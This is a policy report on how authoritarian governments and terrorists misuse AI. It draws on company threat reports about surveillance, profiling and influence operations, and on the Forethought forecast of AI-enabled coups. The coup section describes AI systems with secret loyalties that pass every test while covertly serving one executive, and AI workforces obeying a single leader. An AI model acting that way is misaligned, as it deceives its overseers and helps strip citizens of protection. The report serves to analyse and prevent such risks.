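# Misuse of AI by Authoritarian Rulers and Terrorists, and the Lack of Shared Moral Limits among Developers

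## Who might misuse AI, and how they get it

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means using AI intentionally to cause harm. Fraudsters, for example, use it to imitate a relative's voice, and hackers use it to find weaknesses in software. Two kinds of misuser cause particular concern because their targets can be whole populations: rulers who want to watch, silence or overpower the people they govern, and violent groups who want to kill or terrorise. Neither needs special technology, and much of the concern is about general-purpose AI models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, images and code and can then write, translate, analyse documents or produce software on request. A few companies build the most capable models, called frontier models, and they disagree about which uses to refuse.

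### What counts as misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The word "intentional" excludes accidents and incompetence. A police force that arrests the wrong man because its face-recognition software misidentified him has made an error, but running the same software over footage of a demonstration in order to jail the organisers is misuse, because the police intend the harm and it doesn't result from a software error.

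The police chief would dispute that jailing the organisers was a harm. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that misuse is a contentious and political concept, and keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early and much broader survey, judges the outcome from the victim's point of view.

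Misalignment is a different danger, in which an AI system departs from what its developer or user intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that misuse requires no such departure, since the user supplies the harmful objective and the system may follow instructions faithfully. The two can also occur together. Reducing misalignment can make misuse easier, because a system that reliably follows instructions will also follow harmful ones unless something else stops it. Writing about future systems with general intelligence, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

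### The actors

People use "tyrant" and "terrorist" to condemn as well as to describe. Governments often call peaceful opponents terrorists, and states have never agreed on a single legal definition of terrorism. In this report, a tyrant is anyone who holds or seizes power over a population, escapes accountability to it and uses that power to repress, even if he once won an election. A terrorist is a person or group outside government that attacks or threatens civilians to spread fear for a political, religious or ideological end. Both definitions depend on conduct, regardless of how sympathetic the cause is or what label a government uses.

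Four types of actor within these groups differ in their resources, their goals and how many people they must persuade to help.

| Actor | Resources | Aim | Need for human helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established authoritarian state | Budget, police, courts, data on most citizens, companies that take its orders | To stay in power and suppress opposition | Very large: officers, censors, informers, soldiers |
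| Elected leader or company insider who seeks illegitimate power | Legal authority, or privileged access to AI systems | To seize power or escape the limits on it | Large, and many of the helpers may refuse |
| Organised armed group | Some money and weapons, members with mixed skills | To force political change through violence and fear | Moderate: recruiters, propagandists, technicians, fighters |
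| Lone attacker | Personal savings and skills | To kill, often for a cause or for notoriety | None, so nobody makes up for missing skills |

The last column matters most for what AI might change. Many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens in 2018, but Brundage and colleagues judged that using it efficiently was too expensive for them. People had to listen to the calls and watch the video. Software that picks out the important clips removes much of that labour, along with the chance that the people doing it will object. Autonomous machines also let one person do more damage, and Brundage and colleagues worried especially about individuals with very unusual preferences, because the authorities find them hard to anticipate. They also expected automation to make some people more willing to attack. Even military drone operators, who watch their targets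 through a screen, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, but the owner of a machine that chooses and strikes targets by itself would not have to watch.

### Five routes to capability

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Who can stop a given misuse therefore depends largely on who has the weights.

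The easiest way to get AI is through an ordinary account with a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers. The customer uses the model without access to its weights, and the provider can apply safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring activity and closing accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes several levels of hosted access, from a chat application to an interface that lets customers adapt the model with further training. At every level, the provider can stop misuse that it notices, but the report finds that users still sometimes obtain harmful answers despite the safeguards.

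Someone who wants to avoid a provider's controls can download an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, run and alter. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released such models. The developer can prevent misuse only before release. Afterwards, websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find another copy or keep their own. They can also remove the safeguards more easily than on a hosted model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks and links them to many misuse incidents. If that gap holds, within about a year people will be able to use open-weight models for much of what companies now refuse to let their frontier models do.

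It is still unclear how much harm open-weight models do. Open weights let researchers inspect models, poorer countries adapt them to neglected languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as proof of safety. It also notes that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face are about 400 times larger than others. A very large model can be too big to run on a home computer, so a lone attacker may have to rent machines from a cloud company, which can then intervene.

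Theft of a frontier model would combine the worst features of the other routes, because the thief would have the most capable AI and no provider could stop its use. The developer's security staff can only prevent the theft itself. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights up to December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in by training its own model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. The provider can cut off the account that collects the answers, but it has no control over the finished copy.

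Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In practice, this excludes lone attackers and nearly every armed group. Chip makers, cloud companies and the governments that regulate them can obstruct a state that tries to build one. The United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, partly to hinder their use in domestic surveillance, according to Anderljung and Hazell. Such controls do less against narrow tools. A ruler who wants to recognise faces in a crowd does not need a frontier model, and free face-detection software was already easy to find in 2018.

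Finally, a government can get a developer to cooperate through law, threats or the offer of a contract, and a company's chief executive can instruct the staff to help. The developer's safeguards then offer little protection because the developer can remove them. Courts, legislators, directors and employees can still resist, though few of them are free to do so in an established dictatorship.

A lone attacker can realistically use accounts and downloads, while a large state can try every route. Safeguards on accounts therefore constrain the weakest actors most and hardly constrain a government that owns its own models. But attackers usually need more than AI. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor combines AI with other capabilities, carries out the misuse and causes harm, and society then responds. A toxin design causes no harm until somebody obtains the ingredients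 and makes the toxin, and much of the export control connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals. A propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look genuine. Even when nobody can take the model away, a chemical supplier or a social media company may still be able to stop the misuse or prevent the harm.

### Dual use

Providers cannot simply refuse every request that might help an attacker, because AI is dual-use. The same knowledge or tool can serve harmless or harmful ends. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. Brundage and colleagues observe that a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. A government that buys surveillance tools to catch terrorists can also use them to oppress ordinary citizens. Anderljung and Hazell call this dilemma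 the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Because a restriction can easily prevent more good use than bad, they would restrict AI capabilities only where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and the restriction can be narrow.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with their other means. The case for restricting a model is weak if an attacker could do just as well without it.

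Suppose 300 people with no repair experience each try to fix a washing machine that won't drain. One hundred can search the web, 100 can phone a technician, and 100 can ask an AI model. By evening, 40 of the web searchers, 80 of the callers and 60 of the AI users have fixed their machines. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift as U = HAI/H, where HAI is performance with AI and H is performance without it, so a value of 1.0 means no gain. The uplift here is 60/40, or 1.5, compared with web search, but 60/80, or 0.75, compared with phoning a technician. People who could already call a technician would therefore have been less likely to fix the machine if they had used AI instead.

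The same model can therefore help a lone attacker a great deal and a state weapons laboratory very little. States already have experts, but not enough of them to read everyone's messages, and AI can help them do that.

A ratio can also mislead, because U = 5 whether success rises from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 5 in 1,000 or from 10 in 100 to 50 in 100, though the second increase is far more alarming. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift poorly defined until researchers describe a particular actor, with motives and resources. It recommends measuring success at several points in a task and recording how people used the AI, instead of giving a single verdict on whether uplift occurred.

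Institutions use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute had in mind bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants. Two companies that report "low uplift" may therefore be measuring different things. In uplift experiments, participants in the group without AI may also secretly use it, and a short artificial task may differ greatly from months of real preparation.

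### The 2018 report and its forecasts

People had worried about the misuse of AI for years, but mostly one threat at a time. In February 2017 a workshop at Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and a year later 26 authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded its competitor Anthropic. The report covered technology that existed or was plausible within five years. In the University of Cambridge's accompanying announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of the next five to ten years.

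Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into three domains. Digital security covered automated hacking and tailored deception, physical security covered drones and other robots, and political security covered surveillance, propaganda and faked video. Their central argument was that AI eases the usual trade-off between the quality and quantity of attacks. A fraudulent email written for one victim works better than a generic one but takes skilled labour, which AI can do cheaply and many times over. They therefore expected more attackers, more attacks and targets that had not previously been worth attacking. They also expected attacks that no human could carry out unaided, such as steering every drone in a swarm, and more attacks that investigators could not trace.

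They made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- Researchers should take dual use seriously and alert the relevant people when they foresee harm.
- The field should import good practice from older disciplines such as computer security, for example "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to expose its faults.
- More kinds of people should join the discussion.

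These modest proposals concern who should talk to whom and how researchers should behave, and none would bind a company or a government.

The digital forecasts have proved the most accurate. In 2018 the forecasters knew of no publicly documented AI-based cyberattack; by the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI. Fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery made with AI are also well documented, though nobody has good figures for how common they are. The political forecasts have come true unevenly. Bengio and colleagues describe AI manipulation as real but not yet widespread, whereas Anderljung and Hazell had already cited in 2023 the Chinese government's use of face and voice recognition in its repression of the Uyghurs. The physical forecasts have been slower to come true. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell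 thought autonomous weapons might have appeared on the battlefields of Libya and Ukraine, but still treated their use by non-state groups as a future possibility.

None of the scenarios in the 2018 report involves a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make one. The report's authors were partly right about access. They expected growing limits on powerful AI and suggested that customers might use it through a central provider, much as they now use hosted models, but the best open-weight models have stayed close behind the best hosted ones. The authors were least hopeful about authoritarian governments. They wrote that better detection and policing might stop more criminals and terrorists but would do nothing to prevent abuse by a state that controls the police.

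## How authoritarian states use AI for surveillance and repression

A state that controls the police still has to tell them whom to arrest. Its officials collect data about the population, link each person's records, identify and locate that person, and decide who deserves attention. They then delete a post, threaten a relative or visit someone's home. Secret police forces used to do this with paper files, informers and many clerks. AI can do much of the clerks' work, but an error at one step carries over into the next.

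Most of the recent evidence comes from two American companies' reports on how customers used their products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes similar reports. The companies can read what a police officer typed, which outside investigators almost never can. But they know only about people who chose an American model and were caught, they rarely learn what happened afterwards, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as notable and novel rather than typical.

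### Collecting the data

Machines have intercepted calls and messages for decades. In interception, AI mainly replaces the engineers who build the system. In Mali, one consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform, Lakana 360, covers all three national mobile networks, which have roughly 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, flags people who use encryption, and infers secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant removed the warrant check from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number.

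In Iran, a provincial unit with ties to the security forces used Claude to build a Firefox add-on that looked like a tool for finding prayer times but harvested the identities of social media users. Other projects may never have gone beyond planning. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, possibly in China, who wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The user did not run the monitoring through ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify whether any government had used the tool.

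This kind of data describes devices and accounts, so errors first arise when officials treat a device or account as a person. Families share phones, some people carry two SIM cards, and many people use encryption for reasons unrelated to politics.

### Joining records and finding people

Police can now use software to link a username or other data to a person, by comparing far more records than clerks could. In Mali, Lakana 360 matches voices across SIM cards and checks people against the country's biometric civil register. In Iran, two units fed data into a shared system named Arman. Each person's file held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and included a tab marked "action". One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

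OpenAI also banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare transport bookings with police records. The system would warn the authorities when "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, were travelling. The proposal did not define "high-risk", so even a system that matched the records perfectly could flag people who had done nothing wrong.

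Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports several tests of how well models can do this work. In one, researchers generated posts by invented people in two protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata, and asked models which accounts belonged to the same person. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, did best across 200 tasks. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind when the invented protesters hid their identities better. The posts were artificial and often repetitive, so the ranking of the models is more informative than their scores.

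Anthropic tested whether models could locate people by giving them 6,000 real photographs from the website Flickr, without location tags or search tools. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km. In an earlier study, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street images, had a median error of 151 km, though they saw different pictures and could look around. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had a median error of 385 km, about ten times that of Mythos Preview, but still placed 16.7% of the photographs within 1 km. A police force that cares only about the photographs placed that accurately would lose much less by using Kimi K3 than the difference in median error suggests.

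Text revealed less. The researchers gave six models a week of old Twitter posts from each of 1,697 people and asked where each person lived. The best median error was about 20 km, which is often close enough to identify a city but not a street. At least one model placed 135 of the users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned a place such as a dormitory, venue or street, and another 17 had revealed their location through dialect, local events or sports teams. The models probably located the other 23 by luck. Anthropic had restricted the models' searches to protect the users' privacy, and suspects that an unrestricted search would do better.

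An officer can't arrest anyone based on a location estimate that is off by 20 km, but he may be able to use it to work out which local station should take over. A false link between accounts does more damage because it puts one person's words in another person's file.

### Ranking people for attention

In China, an intelligence operation that collects information on religious groups once had many teams of analysts. Anthropic reports that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The office's subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The office used templates to look for each person's scandals and anything else it might use as leverage.

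A rough calculation shows how much labour it would take to read a whole population's messages. By commonly cited figures, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, in a country of about 16 million people. If everyone in a country of that size wrote 50 ten-word messages a day, they would produce 8 billion words daily. Anthropic estimates that an analyst needs about 2.5 hours to read 37,000 words, so reading every message once would take about 540,000 analyst-hours a day. With eight-hour shifts and a five-day week, the state would need almost 95,000 readers. That is slightly more than the Stasi's entire staff, and it does not include anyone to follow, question or arrest people.

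In the account-linking test, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to read 37,000 words and produce a complete assessment. At that speed, 8 billion words would take about 39,600 hours of machine time a day, or roughly 1,650 parallel sessions running around the clock. These figures depend on the assumptions, and doubling the number of messages would double both totals. A police force would probably run a weaker model on its own computers, but the machines would need to be more than fifty times slower before the number of sessions matched the number of human readers.

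The model's accuracy is a bigger problem than its speed. Suppose that 1,600 of the 16 million people organise opposition, and that the model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Its list would contain 1,440 organisers and about 160,000 other people. At 15 minutes per name, checking the list would take about 5,000 officers a full working day. A government that worries about treating innocent people unjustly has to do this checking, but one that only worries about missing an organiser can skip it and harass everyone on the list.

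The lists in the company reports were much shorter. One Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A student at a Chinese police academy got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting them before they filed a petition, summoning them for a coercive talk or watching their movements. A commercial system for monitoring users in Iran and the Gulf sorted people into six groups, including clerical, military and youth, and attached a confidence rating to each finding. A model can produce such ratings even if nobody has checked how often it is right, although they look like measurements.

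### From the list to the person

The most detailed case of action against individuals concerns Uyghurs in Syria. An operator who worked in Chinese and spoke no Arabic collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Anthropic reports that the operator used Claude to find people who had money troubles, were separated from their families or were losing their convictions, and noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. Chinese police can pressure those relatives. Claude then drafted approaches in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived and checked the deception in the role of an expert. The operator offered people money to report on Uyghur units that had recently joined the new Syrian army. Claude declined requests to help with covert interrogation and to create fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic does not report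 whether anyone accepted the money, and has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

China designates those armed units as terrorists, and many governments recruit informants inside armed groups. But the same operator also watched and planned to discredit journalists in the Uyghur diaspora, including those at the newspaper *Uyghur Post*.

Much repression does not involve arrest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described more than 100 tactics, such as posting a fake obituary for a dissident, filing false complaints to get accounts closed, and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's family. In one incident,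 officers allegedly posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident who seemed to be living in the United States.

OpenAI could confirm parts of this. The false obituary of Jie Lijian had circulated in 2023, and the social media site X had restricted the account of another target, Hui Bo. Other claims were about offline events that outsiders could not check. The user had reason to exaggerate in reports to superiors, but even these included some poor results. One unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments.

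The operations also needed many people. One report mentioned 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. These teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but hundreds of employees still had to run the accounts and harass people offline. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. The company reports support him, since the targets are mostly dissidents, minorities and exiles whom these governments were already pursuing.

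### Influence operations

Governments also try to drown out critics or make their own views look like the public's. Anthropic published nine cases of influence operations and rated most on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one community on one platform) to 6. Some of the operators worked for private clients or opposition movements.

| Who ran it | What they used Claude for | Reach |
|---|---|---|
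| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, loyalty contracts and ratings of staff | 4 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Rewriting news for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish company | Running about 1,000 fake accounts and profiling voters in Malaysia | 2 |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated; one post had about 2,000 views |
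| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans and propaganda in six languages | 3 |
| One supporter of the Awami League, a Bangladeshi party out of power | Batches of invented news for rural viewers | 3 |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating a real activist in live conversations | 2 |
| One operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 pro-government posts | 1 |
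| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Ghost-written testimony for the UN and files on European politicians | 3 |

Most of the material reached few real people. AI makes writing easier, but an operation still has to find an audience. The Central African operation did best because it had a radio station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner had funded. OpenAI saw a similar pattern in a Russian operation that produced a batch of posts from a single prompt. The most popular post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

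OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese operations that drew little or no observable engagement. One posted complaints about the electricity that American data centres use. Its operators also wanted insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The other operation criticised American tariffs. Its operators asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would scrape posts by "key persons" and warn the authorities of risks. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

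### What refusals and bans achieved

Claude and ChatGPT refused some of the worst requests, with mixed results. In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The campaign doesn't seem to have achieved much. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the most popular image had 108.

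In the Central African case, Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. Claude refused a Chinese police user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the same user later obtained guidance that named the ten citizens. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions. Claude rejected the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda more reliably than their requests for surveillance software, which can resemble ordinary programming.

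Closing an account stops the customer from using that model, but it doesn't disable software the customer has already built. After Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, Lakana 360 kept running on local computers with a local model. Klein told Axios that other operators had moved to open models after Anthropic's measures created too much friction. The reports on "cyber special operations" also mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. Neither company can count the police forces that never used an American model, so we can't tell from their reports how common AI-assisted repression is.

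### Whether surveillance prevents protest

The best evidence on the results of AI surveillance comes from an older technology, facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied its use in China by combining news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 that security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract called for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

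The economists first found that places with unrest bought more facial recognition, mostly in the following quarter. But the unrest may not have caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. To test this, they used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but gives a police department no obvious reason to buy facial recognition a quarter later. When they looked only at the unrest that weather could predict, they found similar results.

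Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as though it caused the protests. The researchers instead compared how places reacted to weather that usually brings people out to protest. Such weather produced less unrest where security agencies had already acquired more facial recognition. AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks made no such difference, which makes it less likely that greater wealth or modernity explains the result.

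Police forces that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This fits the labour calculation above, since the state needs fewer officers to watch people and more staff to review what the machines flag.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They measure unrest through news coverage and argue that Chinese censors generally allow coverage of local unrest, but the count would also fall if police broke up protests before reporters arrived. Their data end before language models became widely available, so the data do not show what happens when police can use them to read everybody's messages.

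### Exports and use by democracies

The surveillance contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of their first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys facial recognition to control its own population may therefore help equip other governments.

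Uganda was an early buyer of foreign surveillance AI. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises reporting by the journalist Stephen Kafeero that the government used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down on dissent after protests, and was considering linking it to tax and immigration records. Some suppliers are based outside China. S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean firm, appears to be behind the monitoring system for Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic found briefings in formal Arabic with recommended counter-narratives, and thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf. It banned the account in June 2026, at the pilot stage. In 2023, reporters had found an S2T brochure in leaked Colombian military files, though this doesn't prove that the military bought anything.

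In the future, this trade may look more like the case in Mali than the one in Uganda. One consultant built the system in Mali with a subscription, so export controls on complete surveillance systems would have had little to restrict.

Elected governments use some of the same tools. British police use live facial recognition, which the Home Office promoted in 2025 as a way to catch "high-harm offenders". *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) draws on Home Office documents as well as research on repression in Xinjiang. The cameras can be much the same in Britain and Xinjiang. British protesters are protected mostly by courts, journalists, published rules and a government that can lose an election, rather than by the software. Rules can be bypassed, as in Mali, where the consultant removed the check from the program.

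### The authoritarian data problem

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, and separately Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, have argued that AI will serve autocrats worse than they hope because repression corrupts the data that rulers rely on. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, and censors delete what others dare to write. A model trained on what remains will make the population look contented, and more repression leaves it with less to learn from.

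Company reports contain some evidence that AI can give authoritarian governments a distorted picture of the world. One Chinese contractor had Claude summarise 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for officials and score each one by political sensitivity. The instructions told Claude to put terms such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes. Other users told it to adopt "China's standpoint". Such briefings repeat the government's existing views to its officials in its own vocabulary. Governments and their contractors also create large numbers of fake citizens online, and S2T's apparent project included personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Agencies that measure public opinion may count these personas as real people.

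But the argument applies less to facial recognition and call records, which work even when people hide their opinions. A citizen who praises the president in every message can still appear on camera at a demonstration or carry a phone to a secret meeting. The effect that Beraja and colleagues found was for facial recognition. Rulers can also look abroad for franker data. The Chinese operations followed exiles on X, Facebook and Telegram, where Chinese censors cannot simply delete a post.

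The data problem is therefore worst when a ruler wants to know what people think, and mildest when he wants to know who attended a meeting. *AI-tocracy* measures whether people protested, not whether their rulers understood them. A ruler with good cameras and bad opinion data may catch every organiser without knowing how many people were ready to follow them.

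## How AI could help a small group seize or keep power

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to close the parliament by force needs officers to pass on the order, soldiers to obey it and officials to keep the state running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the other side. Surveillance helps a ruler find disloyal people, but it does not remove his need for supporters. Some researchers worry that future AI could make possible an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. No known coup has worked this way, so the argument is a forecast. The evidence for it so far consists of a few experiments and some facts about how AI companies work.

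### Why rulers need supporters

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet leaders detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1973, two senior American officials resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, but a third official then fired the prosecutor.

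Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built a theory on this dependence in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their "selectorate" is everyone with a say in choosing the ruler, and their "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. The coalition may be nearly half the voters in a democracy but only a few dozen officers in a military regime.

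The number of supporters a ruler needs affects how he spends money. If he has $100 million and needs 100 generals, he can give each $1 million. If he needs 5 million voters, the same money comes to $20 each, and he would do better to build roads or hospitals that everyone can use. Rulers who need many supporters therefore have more reason to govern well.

A small coalition is also more loyal. A supporter who helps a challenger risks losing his place, because the challenger can later fill his own coalition with other people. In a simple version of the theory, the defector's chance of a place is W/S, where W is the size of the coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. With W = 1,000 and S = 100,000, the chance is 1%. If the ruler needs only 100 supporters, it falls to 0.1%, and each supporter's share of the rewards is ten times larger. Automation could reduce W much further by replacing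 supporters with machines, which need no reward and can't defect for a better one, though someone else might take control of them.

### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can operate robots well enough to replace soldiers. If such AI needs no more computation than a human brain, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, whereas the average American works about 1,800.

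Forethought's report identifies three risk factors. One is an AI workforce that obeys only the head of an institution. Armies, ministries and companies will automate to keep up with their rivals, and every soldier or clerk they replace is one fewer person who might refuse an illegal order. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be this loyal by default, since many people will press for systems that follow the law. But in one of its scenarios, a country hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the engineers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. Even a rule that puts the law first may not help in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal. The Pentagon's demand in 2026 for contracts that allow "all lawful uses"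 also leaves open who decides what is lawful in such a dispute.

Another risk factor is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The term describes the system's behavior and doesn't imply that it has feelings. A ministry might buy an AI adviser that passes every test and gives good advice for years, but helps the head of the company that built it when he tries to take power. If AI had already replaced his engineers, he could order it to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into their successors without further tampering from him. The loyalty could eventually reach the army through weapons that these models had designed.

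The last risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Executives at the few companies that build frontier models, or the officials who supervise those companies, could keep the best models for themselves and cite security as the reason. Companies already restrict models for good reasons. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to its own staff and selected outside organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. This kept the model away from criminals, but it also let one company decide who could prepare for such attacks. Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies, because open access would help terrorists and exclusive access would help one person seize power.

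The risk factors also reinforce each other. A head of state with the best AI strategist could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army. A chief executive with the best AI researchers could hide a system's loyalty so well that outside auditors, who have weaker tools, would miss it.

### Routes to power

Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a military coup when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A president could order robot soldiers to occupy the capital, or the chief executive of a company could use a secret loyalty built into the robots to turn them against the government. Someone with exclusive access to the best hacking tools could disable some of the army's machines and take over the others. This would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of the machines, because they might share flaws.

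AI could also help a coup succeed without robots. Officers who rely on one AI adviser might all receive the same false message that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Commanders often join a coup because they expect it to win, so the message could persuade enough of them to join that the coup does succeed.

A company could also build its own armed force. Today that would take thousands of workers, and somebody would notice. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its research, then its factories, and earns trillions of dollars. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones and uses them to attack the country's leaders. This route is the most speculative because it requires robots that can do nearly every job in a factory. Factories also need land, electricity and raw materials, which are much harder to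 hide than software.

An elected leader may be able to seize or keep power without a coup. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they have become less common, and researchers now worry more about leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time. Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. For example, a tax office that can examine only a few returns could use AI to examine those of every opposition donor. A leader could also replace an electoral commission's staff with software that he controls, or use AI to get better legal and political advice than his opponents have and find gaps in the constitution.

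Governments that live off oil often become less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Forethought expects a similar effect if governments can raise most of their revenue from a few AI companies. Gradually weakening accountability requires a smaller advance on present technology than the other routes to power. Governments already use AI to watch and profile their opponents, and they can enforce laws selectively without robot soldiers.

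### Counting the people a coup needs

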